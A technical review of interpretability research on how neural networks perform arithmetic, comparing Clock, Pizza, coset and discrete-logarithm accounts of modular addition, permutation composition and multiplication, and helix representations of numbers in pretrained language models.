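Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures for sorting trained networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and answer. One gradient describes how the score for an answer changes when the embedding of a moves slightly, and the other does the same for b. If a and b enter the calculation only through the sum of their embeddings, the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the two gradients differ in direction by the angle w(a−b), and the cosine of that angle averages zero over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%, which is too low for a Pizza but also well above the zero of an ideal Clock.

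The second measure, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a−b, divided by their spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference largely determines the score, as it should in a Pizza, and a value near 1 means the difference hardly matters. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues put typical Pizzas between 0 and 0.4 and typical Clocks between 0.4 and 1.

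They also isolated one circle at a time and fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's 205,379 scores. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. The wrong formula fits this well because both contain the cosine of a+b−c. By a short calculation, a multiple of that cosine alone would explain about 81% of the variance of an ideal Pizza, so a good fit to the Clock formula is evidence for a Clock only if it is clearly better than that. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the corresponding fits were between 93% and 98%.

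To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. One-layer networks with mostly constant attention became Pizzas and those with mostly ordinary attention became Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. As they widened the networks from 32 to 512 dimensions, a Clock required a higher proportion of ordinary attention. They attribute this to the MLP, which becomes more capable as the network widens, while each attention weight remains a single number. After several attempts, they also found a Pizza at width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention (gradient symmetricity 0.995, distance irrelevance 0.156). So neither the architecture nor the presence of a circle is enough to identify the algorithm. Some networks may also use a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

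Many networks had no clean circles. Among the transformers that reached full accuracy, 34% of those with one layer met Zhong and colleagues' standard for circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

### One algorithm behind both?

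*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, argues that Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs all carry out the same abstract procedure, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors that share no divisor other than 1, the remainders for the factors determine the remainder for the whole. For example, 91 is 7×13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. To add modulo 91, one can therefore add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and find the number that fits both results. The numbers that fit one of the results, such as 3, 10, 17 and so on for remainder 3 modulo 7, form a coset.

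With 66 numbers and frequency 11, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on share a single point on the circle and form a coset. A neuron that responds to that part of the circle therefore responds to a number's remainder modulo 6. With 67 numbers, no two share a point because 67 is prime, but 6 is only 5.4° from 0, and 12 is 5.4° beyond that. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the one candidate that fits them all gets the highest total score.

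They prove that if a network's frequencies are random, the number it needs for the right answer to lead the wrong ones by a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of the maximum total. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The number of frequencies they counted in trained Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs also grew logarithmically with the modulus.

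McCracken and colleagues also found that, in all three kinds of network, the input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. In many of their MLPs, replacing the neurons with such formulas left the accuracy at 100%. When the modulus was 66, the networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets disproportionately often, which fits the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem. However, they often learned only one such frequency alongside several that did not divide 66, and neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike. The researchers therefore gave up their original hypothesis that networks learn the exact theorem.

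The abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues describe explains how different circles work together, and it covers prime and composite moduli in the same way. It does not explain how a network gets from a and b to a+b on any one circle, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. They accept this and compare the two to different programs for the same search procedure. The algorithm therefore leaves out the step that would show whether a network multiplies complex numbers. It is also so general that almost any network that adds up cosine scores from a few frequencies would fit it. MLPs with one layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency instead of a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why learned embeddings or an extra layer change this.

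Several of the same researchers later argued, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice. They downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the inputs to its MLP neurons for one frequency. These inputs should lie on a circle if attention has already multiplied the two points, but they filled a disc, as in a Pizza. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variance. The researchers then trained hundreds of one-layer networks and recorded which inputs each neuron responded to most strongly. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, networks with ordinary and constant attention differed by only 0.024, whereas both were about 0.1 from a plain MLP that adds the embeddings.

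The disc is good evidence that attention does not do the multiplying in that network. It is weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' account, in which the MLP neurons supply many of the products *after* receiving these inputs. The disc also doesn't explain why distance irrelevance, which concerns the final scores, was 0.85 in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks and 0.17 in the other. The newly trained networks are not exact replications, since they learned from batches of 59 sums rather than the whole training set at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still treats the Clock and the Pizza as different algorithms.

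### Permutations: matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over networks that compose permutations. Five items can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing one reordering after another gives the same result as a single reordering. The network receives two permutations and has to output the combined one. Unlike in addition, the order of the inputs matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the permutations. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposed algorithm in three steps: the embeddings supply the matrices for the inputs a and b, the MLP multiplies them, and the output layer multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c and takes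 the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the correct answer, because the final product is then the identity matrix. For remainders, the matrices are 2×2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so this algorithm is the Clock.

According to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, the evidence is that each neuron's weights are a combination of entries from the matrices of a single irreducible representation, one that does not split into smaller ones. This shows that the networks contain the matrix entries needed for the multiplication. But Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU step, where the multiplication was supposed to happen, as a black box.

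In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same design on permutations of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. In their account, one neuron might help test whether the combined permutation puts item 5 first. The permutations that do so form a coset. The neuron assigns one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to each input, depending on the input's own coset, and the two values add up to zero exactly when the combined permutation puts item 5 first. A second neuron has the signs reversed, and together the two neurons give the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only in that case. With five items, there are 25 combinations of item and position, and the tests for all of them together identify the permutation.

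Stander and colleagues checked this by measuring how much a neuron's input varies within the cosets of a subgroup, relative to its variation overall. For one neuron the ratio fell from 2.96 at training step 100,000 to less than 0.00001 at step 130,000, and almost every neuron ended up with a few discrete values that matched the cosets of some subgroup. They also intervened on the network to test for the properties that their circuit should have. These interventions are weak evidence for cosets, because Wu and colleagues later repeated them on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold and got qualitatively similar results.

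Wu and colleagues found that both observations were true of every network they examined. The matrices of some representations rearrange a small set of points. For permutations of five items, one such set consists of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each neuron uses one pair of these points, so its weights are combinations of matrix entries and also stay constant on cosets. This explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which earlier accounts could not explain. The smallest set for the more common representation has 5 points and requires 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the less common one has 10 points and requires 100 neurons.

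In this explanation, each neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, then applies a ReLU. The output layer combines the results so that the right answer scores highest. No step multiplies the matrices of the two permutations. The Pizza has the same structure.

Wu and colleagues tested the three explanations by using each to try to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. An explanation that captures what the network does should allow a proof that is shorter than checking every input. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The proofs guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which deviated from the explanation in identifiable ways. Proofs based on cosets alone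 guaranteed nothing for any of the 100, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either. They caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, since they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when constructing the proof. Still, McCracken and colleagues rely on the coset result when they extend their account from addition to permutations, and cosets seem to be only part of what the permutation networks learn.

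## Multiplication modulo a prime: turning products into sums

Multiplication modulo a prime is more like multiplying complex numbers in polar form than any other task researchers have studied inside a transformer. In both, a logarithm turns products into sums, and the sums wrap around a circle. Nguyen trained a small transformer to multiply modulo 113 and found good evidence that it had learned such a logarithm. The pattern is easy to miss because the numbers are not in their usual order around the circle.

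### Every number as a power of 3

If you start with 1 and repeatedly multiply by 3, subtracting multiples of 113 whenever the result exceeds 112, you get 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40, 7 and so on. The sequence passes through every number from 1 to 112 before returning to 1 at the 112th step. A number whose powers reach every nonzero remainder is called a primitive root, and every prime has at least one. Each nonzero remainder modulo 113 is therefore 3 to some power between 0 and 111, and that exponent is its discrete logarithm to base 3.

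To multiply two numbers, one adds their exponents. For example, 17 is 3⁵ and 40 is 3⁷, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 17×40 = 680 = 6×113 + 2. If the exponents add up to 112 or more, one subtracts 112, because 3¹¹² is 1. With α and β for the discrete logarithms of a and b,

$$ab\equiv 3^{(\alpha+\beta)\bmod 112}\pmod{113}.$$

Without zero, the multiplication table modulo 113 is just the addition table modulo 112 with different labels. A network that can add numbers on circles could therefore multiply them too, if it gave them different positions. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) writes these positions as complex numbers of length one. For a prime p, the remainder x goes to

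$$e^{2\pi i\,\log x/(p-1)}.$$

The formula in that paper has p in the denominator, but the exponents repeat every p−1 steps, so the denominator must be p−1 for each cycle to return to its starting point on the circle.

The transformer does not have to calculate logarithms, because its embedding table can store their cosines and sines. The addition network's table does the same for the numbers themselves. This works only for small primes. For primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to find discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer, and some widely used encryption depends on that difficulty.

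### A spectrum that looked flat

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. They then took the Fourier transform of the embeddings with the numbers in the usual order (0, 1, 2 and so on). A few frequencies stood out for addition, but for multiplication all frequencies were about equally strong, and the cosine parts were stronger than the sine parts. They concluded that multiplication uses every frequency.

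A network with a single clean circle would also give this result if the numbers on it were in logarithmic order. By a classical theorem about Gauss sums, a cosine and sine wave in the discrete logarithm together have exactly the same strength at every ordinary frequency. Logarithmic order might also explain the cosine bias. Modulo 113, −1 is 3⁵⁶, so the logarithms of x and −x differ by 56. A wave that completes an even number of cycles in logarithmic order therefore has the same value at x and −x, so it consists entirely of ordinary cosines. A wave of odd frequency consists entirely of ordinary sines. The same holds modulo 97, so the bias would appear if even frequencies were stronger in Furuta and colleagues' networks. Checking this would require reordering their embeddings by discrete logarithm.

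Furuta and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggested a link between addition and multiplication. They took a network that had learned addition, froze its attention and MLP weights, and trained new embeddings and output weights on multiplication. The network learned to multiply, but it failed when they instead froze the addition embeddings and trained the rest. One would expect both results if the two operations share a calculation but need the numbers in different positions on the circles.

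This test is crude, however, because frozen weights from a subtraction network did not even help a new network learn subtraction. Networks could also learn multiplication with frozen random embeddings, so they don't need a particular pattern in the embedding. Random vectors keep all the numbers distinct in many dimensions, and later layers can extract whatever function they need. Addition embeddings have probably lost too much information for that, since training has reduced them to a few circles with the numbers in the wrong order for multiplication.

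Nguyen is right that Furuta and colleagues (2024) missed the structure of multiplication because they analysed it in the usual order, but wrong to say the same of Doshi, He and colleagues (2024). *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, their paper, used the discrete logarithm from the start. They gave weights for a two-layer network of squaring neurons that multiplies modulo a prime, with each weight a cosine of the logarithm. They then trained a network of 500 neurons on half of the pairs modulo 97 and found that its weights were periodic when reordered by logarithm.

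Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found the same hidden order without a neural network, using kernel machines, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. After each round of fitting, they measured which combinations of input coordinates affected the predictions most, and used the resulting matrix to transform the inputs for the next round. For addition modulo 61, the matrix developed diagonal stripes because its entries depended only on how far apart two numbers were. For multiplication, the matrix looked like noise until they sorted its rows and columns by discrete logarithm to base 2, which revealed the stripes.

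They also transformed the inputs with *random* striped matrices. Standard kernel machines then learned modular arithmetic easily, and neural networks learned it much faster. The stripes are therefore enough to make the task easy, though this does not show that a network trained in the ordinary way depends on them.

### Four frequencies in a transformer

Nguyen did the corresponding analysis on a transformer, with the same network and training settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. The task was now multiplication, and the inputs excluded zero, which left 112×112 = 12,544 pairs. Nguyen trained the network on 3,763 of them, which it had memorised by about epoch 500. Its loss on the other pairs dropped suddenly between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, and its final accuracy on them was 100%.

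Nguyen then took Fourier transforms of the embeddings and the MLP neurons' activations, once with the numbers in their usual order and once with the numbers in order of their logarithms to base 3. The Gini coefficient in the first row of the table measures how unevenly the strength of the embeddings is spread over the frequencies. It is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if nearly all the strength is at one of them.

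| Measure | Usual order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embeddings | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies more than five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The four key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. The reordering is very unlikely to have created these peaks by chance, because the task alone determines the order and Nguyen did not fit it to the network. Using another of the 48 primitive roots modulo 113 as the base would rename the frequencies but not change their number.

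When Nguyen plotted individual neurons' activations with both inputs in logarithmic order, diagonal stripes appeared. A neuron with such stripes responds to the sum of the logarithms, α+β, as it should if the network multiplies by adding exponents. Nguyen calls the method the Discrete-Log Clock and derives it from the same trigonometric identities as the Clock for addition. The evidence that the network uses these identities is weaker. Neurons in a Pizza also have a single frequency each, and Nguyen did not apply the measures Zhong and colleagues used to tell the two apart, check the coefficients of the products as Nanda and colleagues did, or run ablation or patching experiments. The results therefore support the claim that the network adds logarithms on a few circles, but do not show how it combines two points on a circle.

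Nguyen also reports that, in follow-up experiments, networks trained on ten primes between 59 and 113 all had 4 to 7 key frequencies in logarithmic order. For the prime 113, about 80% of random seeds led to the same mechanism, with Gini coefficients between 0.45 and 0.61. The paper does not give the number of seeds or explain what the remaining 20% learned. It is a short workshop paper by a single author and covers these follow-ups in only a few sentences.

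Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that addition and multiplication lead to the same geometry because they share rules such as ab = ba and (ab)c = a(bc). They trained 20 networks per task and measured how much each network's predictions differed between inputs that should have the same answer. Networks reached perfect test accuracy once these differences fell below a certain level. This is partly true by definition, since a network that gets every product right must also give the same answer for ab and ba. Hwang and Park also made networks generalise sooner by encouraging them to follow the rules during training, which is stronger evidence.

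Nguyen's main lesson is that a Fourier analysis has to order the numbers in a way that suits the operation. The same applies when looking for complex arithmetic in a language model. If a model represented 3+2i by its argument, a Fourier transform over the real parts 0, 1, 2 and so on might show nothing, because the argument depends on both the real and imaginary parts. That result would not rule out the representation, since the analysis may have been unable to detect it.

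This is hard to arrange for modular exponentiation. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained models to find the remainder when a^b is divided by c, with c from 1 to 100. They plotted the embeddings along their main directions and coloured the points by properties such as whether a number is a primitive root modulo 11, but saw no clear structure. Such a plot would not reveal waves in a discrete logarithm, and no single logarithmic order would have suited the task, because the order changes with c. Nguyen has trained a two-layer transformer that computes a^b modulo 41 perfectly, but does not yet know how it works.

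### A number that behaves like i

Modulo 113, the number 98 squares to −1, as i does in the complex numbers, because 98² is 9,604, which is one less than 85×113. Nguyen does not discuss this number. The calculations below apply to the idealised algorithm and are not measurements on the trained network.

Multiplying by i rotates the complex plane by 90°. Multiplying by 98 modulo 113 is also a quarter turn, on the circle of frequency 1, because 98 is 3²⁸ and 28 is a quarter of 112. Starting from 2, repeated multiplication by 98 gives 83, 111, 30 and then 2 again, while repeated multiplication by i gives 2i, −2, −2i and 2. The second results match exactly, since 111 is −2 modulo 113.

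At frequency k the turn is k times as large. On the network's own circles, multiplying by 98 therefore turns the points through 180° at frequency 2, where it acts as −1, and through 270° at frequency 47, where it acts as −i. At frequencies 8 and 56 it makes a whole number of full turns, so it acts as 1. It makes a quarter turn, in one direction or the other, only at odd frequencies. The direction has no deeper meaning, because it depends on the choice of primitive root. The other square root of −1 modulo 113 is 15, which always turns the points the opposite way from 98.

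Frequency 47 is the only odd one of the four. At an even frequency, x and −x share a point, so the network needs frequency 47 to tell the right answer from its negative. If all four frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 4 and its negative 2. Without frequency 47, both would score 3. This could be tested by removing that frequency from the trained network, which should make it confuse answers with their negatives unless weaker frequencies outside the main four keep them apart. Frequency 56 has only two points, one for even exponents and one for odd exponents, so it records whether a number is a square modulo 113.

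Complex numbers also work in this system if we write 98 for i. Then 3+2i becomes 3+196 = 199, which is 86 modulo 113, and 1−4i becomes 61. The product of 86 and 61 is 5,246, which is 48 modulo 113. The exact product, 11−10i, becomes 11−980 = −969, which is also 48. Adding exponents gives the same result. Since 86 is 3⁵⁹ and 61 is 3¹⁰², their product is 3¹⁶¹. Subtracting 112 from the exponent gives 3⁴⁹, which is 48.

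So the network's result would agree with complex multiplication, but the angles it used would not be the arguments of the two complex numbers. At frequency 1, 86 is at 189.6° and 61 is at 327.9°, while the arguments of 3+2i and 1−4i are 33.7° and −76.0°. The result would also not be enough to recover 11−10i, because 48 also stands for the ordinary number 48 and for infinitely many other complex numbers.

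### What the complex plane adds

An ordinary complex number also has a logarithm that turns products into sums:

$$\ln(re^{i\theta})=\ln r+i\theta.$$

The imaginary part of a complex number's logarithm is its argument, and arguments add on a circle, as discrete logarithms do. The real part is the logarithm of the modulus, which adds on an unbounded line. For 3+2i and 1−4i, the real parts are 1.282 and 1.417, and their sum, 2.699, is the logarithm of √221. Multiplication modulo 113 has no such line, because every exponent wraps round. A language model that multiplied in polar form would need a second mechanism for the moduli that still worked when the product was larger than either factor.

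A language model would also have to find the logarithms, which would be one of the hardest steps. In Nguyen's small network, each number is a single token and its position on the circles comes straight from the embedding table. A language model normally receives 3+2i as several tokens, and neither the 3 nor the 2 determines the argument by itself. The model would have to combine the two parts and calculate an angle from them before it could start to add.

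The rectangular rule avoids angles but needs a combination of products and sums, such as ac−bd. Doshi and colleagues have a hypothesis about which functions of two remainders a network can learn from examples. It should succeed if the function has the form

$$h\big(g_1(a)+g_2(b)\big),$$

which means that one can relabel each input separately, add the labels and then relabel the sum. Multiplication has this form, with the discrete logarithm for both g₁ and g₂ and a power of the primitive root for h. So does (a+b)². Their experiments suggest that networks have much more trouble with functions that do not.

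The results from Furuta and colleagues mostly fit the hypothesis of Doshi and colleagues, which has not been proved. Their transformers learned (a+b)² from 30% of the pairs but needed 80% for a²+ab+b². Furuta and colleagues attribute the difference to factorisation, but modulo 97 the second expression does factorise, as (a−35b)(a−61b). Each factor mixes a and b, so separate logarithms of a and b do not help. The form of the function is therefore a better explanation. However, the networks did learn a²+ab+b² with more data, so the boundary between learnable and unlearnable functions is not absolute.

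For functions outside this class, Doshi and colleagues built a larger network by hand, in which separate parts calculate the products and another part adds the results. A similar network could calculate ac−bd modulo a prime with two multiplications and a subtraction. It would be following the rectangular rule, even though each multiplication would use circles internally. A circle inside a model that solves a+bi problems could therefore be part of either method.

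### Zero and other numbers without an inverse

Zero has no logarithm in either system. In the complex plane, it has modulus 0 and no argument, and modulo 113 it is not a power of 3. Nguyen left zero out. The network that Doshi and colleagues designed has a neuron that activates only when an input is zero and then adds to the score for the answer 0. The multiplication experiments in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) also included zero in training.

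When the modulus is composite, other numbers cause the same difficulty. Modulo 15, for example, 3×4 and 3×14 are both 12, so multiplying by 3 can't be undone. Chen and colleagues propose that a transformer sorts the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus, because division is possible again within most of the resulting groups.

The numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form such a group modulo 15. Its identity is 6, since multiplying any of the four by 6 leaves it unchanged. The successive powers of 3 are 3, 9, 12 and 6, so these numbers can be placed on a circle at 90°, 180°, 270° and 0°. The number 4 is not in the group, but 4×6 is 24, which equals 9 modulo 15, and 9 is in the group. Since 6×3 equals 3, 4×3 equals 9×3. Adding the 180° of 9 to the 90° of 3 gives 270°, the position of 12.

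Chen and colleagues' main network multiplies modulo 165, which is 3×5×11. The numbers from 0 to 164 fall into eight groups. The largest has 80 members, and zero is in a group of its own. No single circle can hold all 80 members in order, because their multiplication table combines cycles of 2, 4 and 10 steps. When Chen and colleagues ordered the 80 numbers along these cycles, 8 of the 79 available frequencies accounted for 97.0% of the variation in the group's embeddings. The pattern is less striking in the smaller groups, such as one where the network uses four of only seven available frequencies.

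One attention head's weights change in blocks that match the boundaries between groups, while the other three heads show finer patterns within the blocks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first head helps identify the group that contains the answer, and that the output layer then compares the candidates within that group. But a network without attention learned the task faster and just as well, so attention cannot be essential for this sorting. Chen and colleagues think the MLP can do both jobs when it receives the two embeddings side by side.

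Their formula for the scores works best for the smallest groups. It explains 99.4% of the variance when the answer is in a group of two numbers, but only 71.2% when the answer is in the group of 80. The corresponding figure for Nanda and colleagues' addition network was 95%. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational and plan to test it with ablations and activation patching. They also restrict the theory to moduli that are not divisible by any square greater than 1. Modulo 12, for instance, 6×6 is 0, so the group that contains 6 has no number that works like 1 in multiplication.

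## Two-digit addition in pretrained language models: numbers on a helix

Circles are less obviously suited to ordinary addition than to modular addition, because ordinary sums do not wrap around. Even so, researchers have found that many models trained on ordinary text represent numbers on circles, and also along a direction roughly ordered by size. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combine the circles and this direction into a helix, and argue that models add using a version of the Clock algorithm. Their evidence for the helix is much stronger than their evidence for the Clock algorithm.

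### Rough size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, in which every number is a single token. The sums were phrased as short instructions, such as "Put together 15 and 93", and after training the model got 99.74% of unseen sums right. To measure how much each layer raises or lowers the score of each possible answer, they multiplied that layer's output by the model's final matrix.

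For 15+93, some layers raise the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raise the scores of numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raises the scores of even numbers. A Fourier transform of the scores has peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 completes two cycles every five numbers, so it also depends on the remainder modulo 5. Much slower waves encode the approximate size of the answer. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 98, 108 and 118, and the slow waves change little between 107 and 108, but their sum is highest at 108.

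Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs both kinds of wave by removing one kind at a time from the outputs of its layers. They counted waves with periods longer than about 10.4 as slow. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Fast | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

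As expected, without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right; without fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly works out the remainders. But the MLPs must also supply remainders, which can partly make up for losing those from attention. Removing the fast waves lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points if done only in attention, by less than 2 if done only in the MLPs, and by 73 if done in both.

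The same peaks appear in GPT-J and Phi-2, which Zhou and colleagues prompted with four worked examples instead of training further. When GPT-J gave a wrong answer, it was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, the figure was 100%. These errors fit a mechanism that gets the last digit from a circle of period 10, but a model that added digit by digit would also make them if it erred on any digit but the last.

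### Digits or size?

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, take errors of this kind as a sign that models represent each digit separately. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored a number as one noisy quantity, then when the right answer is 833, it should give wrong answers such as 831 and 834 more often than 823.

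Levy and Geva trained a linear probe for each digit. The probe maps the residual stream at the number's last token to a point on a circle, where the digit d belongs at 36°·d. On unseen numbers up to 2,000, these probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for the numbers' digits in base 9 or base 11 succeeded at most 12% of the time. A probe for the whole number, with 2,000 positions on one circle, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but Llama's has one token for each number up to 999, so Llama has to learn from the text that 375 contains a 7.

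These circles are hard to tell apart from Fourier features. The circle for the last digit is identical to a Fourier feature of period 10. The tens digit of 37 is 3, which belongs at 108° on the digit circle, while a Fourier feature of period 100 puts 37 at 133.2°. But a linear probe can rotate the whole period-100 circle back by 16.2°, which puts each two-digit number within 16.2° of its tens digit. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the nearest digit is always the correct one. Levy and Geva's probes would therefore work in principle even if the model had no separate circle for the tens digit.

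They also intervened on the circles. Given 375+0, Llama normally answers 375. Rotating the tens digit's circle by 180° should add 5 to that digit, modulo 10, and change the answer to 325. The model gave the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half, for example by missing the intended digit by one. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circles clearly affect the answer, but most edits did not produce the intended answer.

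One possible reason for this, which Levy and Geva did not test, is that the model may also store parity in a separate direction. Adding 5 to the last digit switches a number between odd and even, but editing only the circle of period 10 would leave the old parity in place. An edit meant to turn a 7 into a 2 would then produce a number that is 2 on one feature and odd on another. The natural compromise would be 1 or 3, the odd digits closest to 2.

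The evidence that models represent numbers along a line comes from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024). They gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the right number. Because the numbers varied so much in length, a probe can get a high correlation largely from the number of digits, and in the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B the predictions did cluster by length.

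Zhu and colleagues then shifted Mistral's activations in the direction of larger numbers while it was answering. Its answer became larger in up to 73% of cases. The test was lenient because any increase counted as a success. Levy and Geva adapted the method to aim for a specific number, and the model gave exactly that number less than 1% of the time. The line therefore seems to hold a usable estimate of size but not an exact value.

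Zhu and colleagues used logarithms only because their numbers covered a wide range, so their result doesn't show that the models use a logarithmic scale. A direction that held the *logarithm* of a number could be useful for multiplying moduli in polar form.

### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, whose MLP layers have a simpler design than Llama's.

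They first looked at GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer. A Fourier transform over the numbers from 0 to 360 showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. In addition, the direction in which the numbers from 0 to 99 vary most is close to a straight line in a. The line breaks at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to have a different representation. To describe both patterns at once, Kantamneni and Tegmark model the residual stream for the number a as

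$$h_a=C\,B(a)^{\top},$$
$$B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big],\qquad T=[2,5,10,100].$$

The nine entries of B(a) are the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. The matrix C, fit by linear regression, assigns each entry a direction in the residual stream. A single period would give an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase, and the four periods together give a generalized helix, in which four circles share one line. The circle of period 2 collapses to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine is zero for every whole number. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period 100 partly because that wave is strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

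For 36+59, the positions are as follows.

| Component | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |

In each row, the entry for 95 is the sum of the other two, minus a full turn where necessary. The circle of period 10 gives the answer's last digit, 5. The circle of period 100 shows that the answer is around 95 but can't distinguish 95 from 195. The line can separate those two numbers even if it is imprecise.

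### Testing the fit by patching

A helix can fit the activations well without affecting the model's output, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum a′+b and replaced its activations at the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer to a+b. Patching in the real activations for a gives a benchmark, since no fit should do much better.

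They compared the helix with three alternatives. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the nine directions in which the activations vary most, whatever those directions mean. The circle fit drops the line from the helix, and the polynomial fit uses powers of *a* instead of waves. The table gives the largest effect at any layer.

| Task | Real activations | Helix | Circle | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
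| a+b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a−23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a×1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x−a=0 for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activations, compared with 73% for PCA. Most of this comes from the circles, since dropping the line lowers the recovery only slightly. The polynomial, a smooth curve through the numbers, recovers only 37%.

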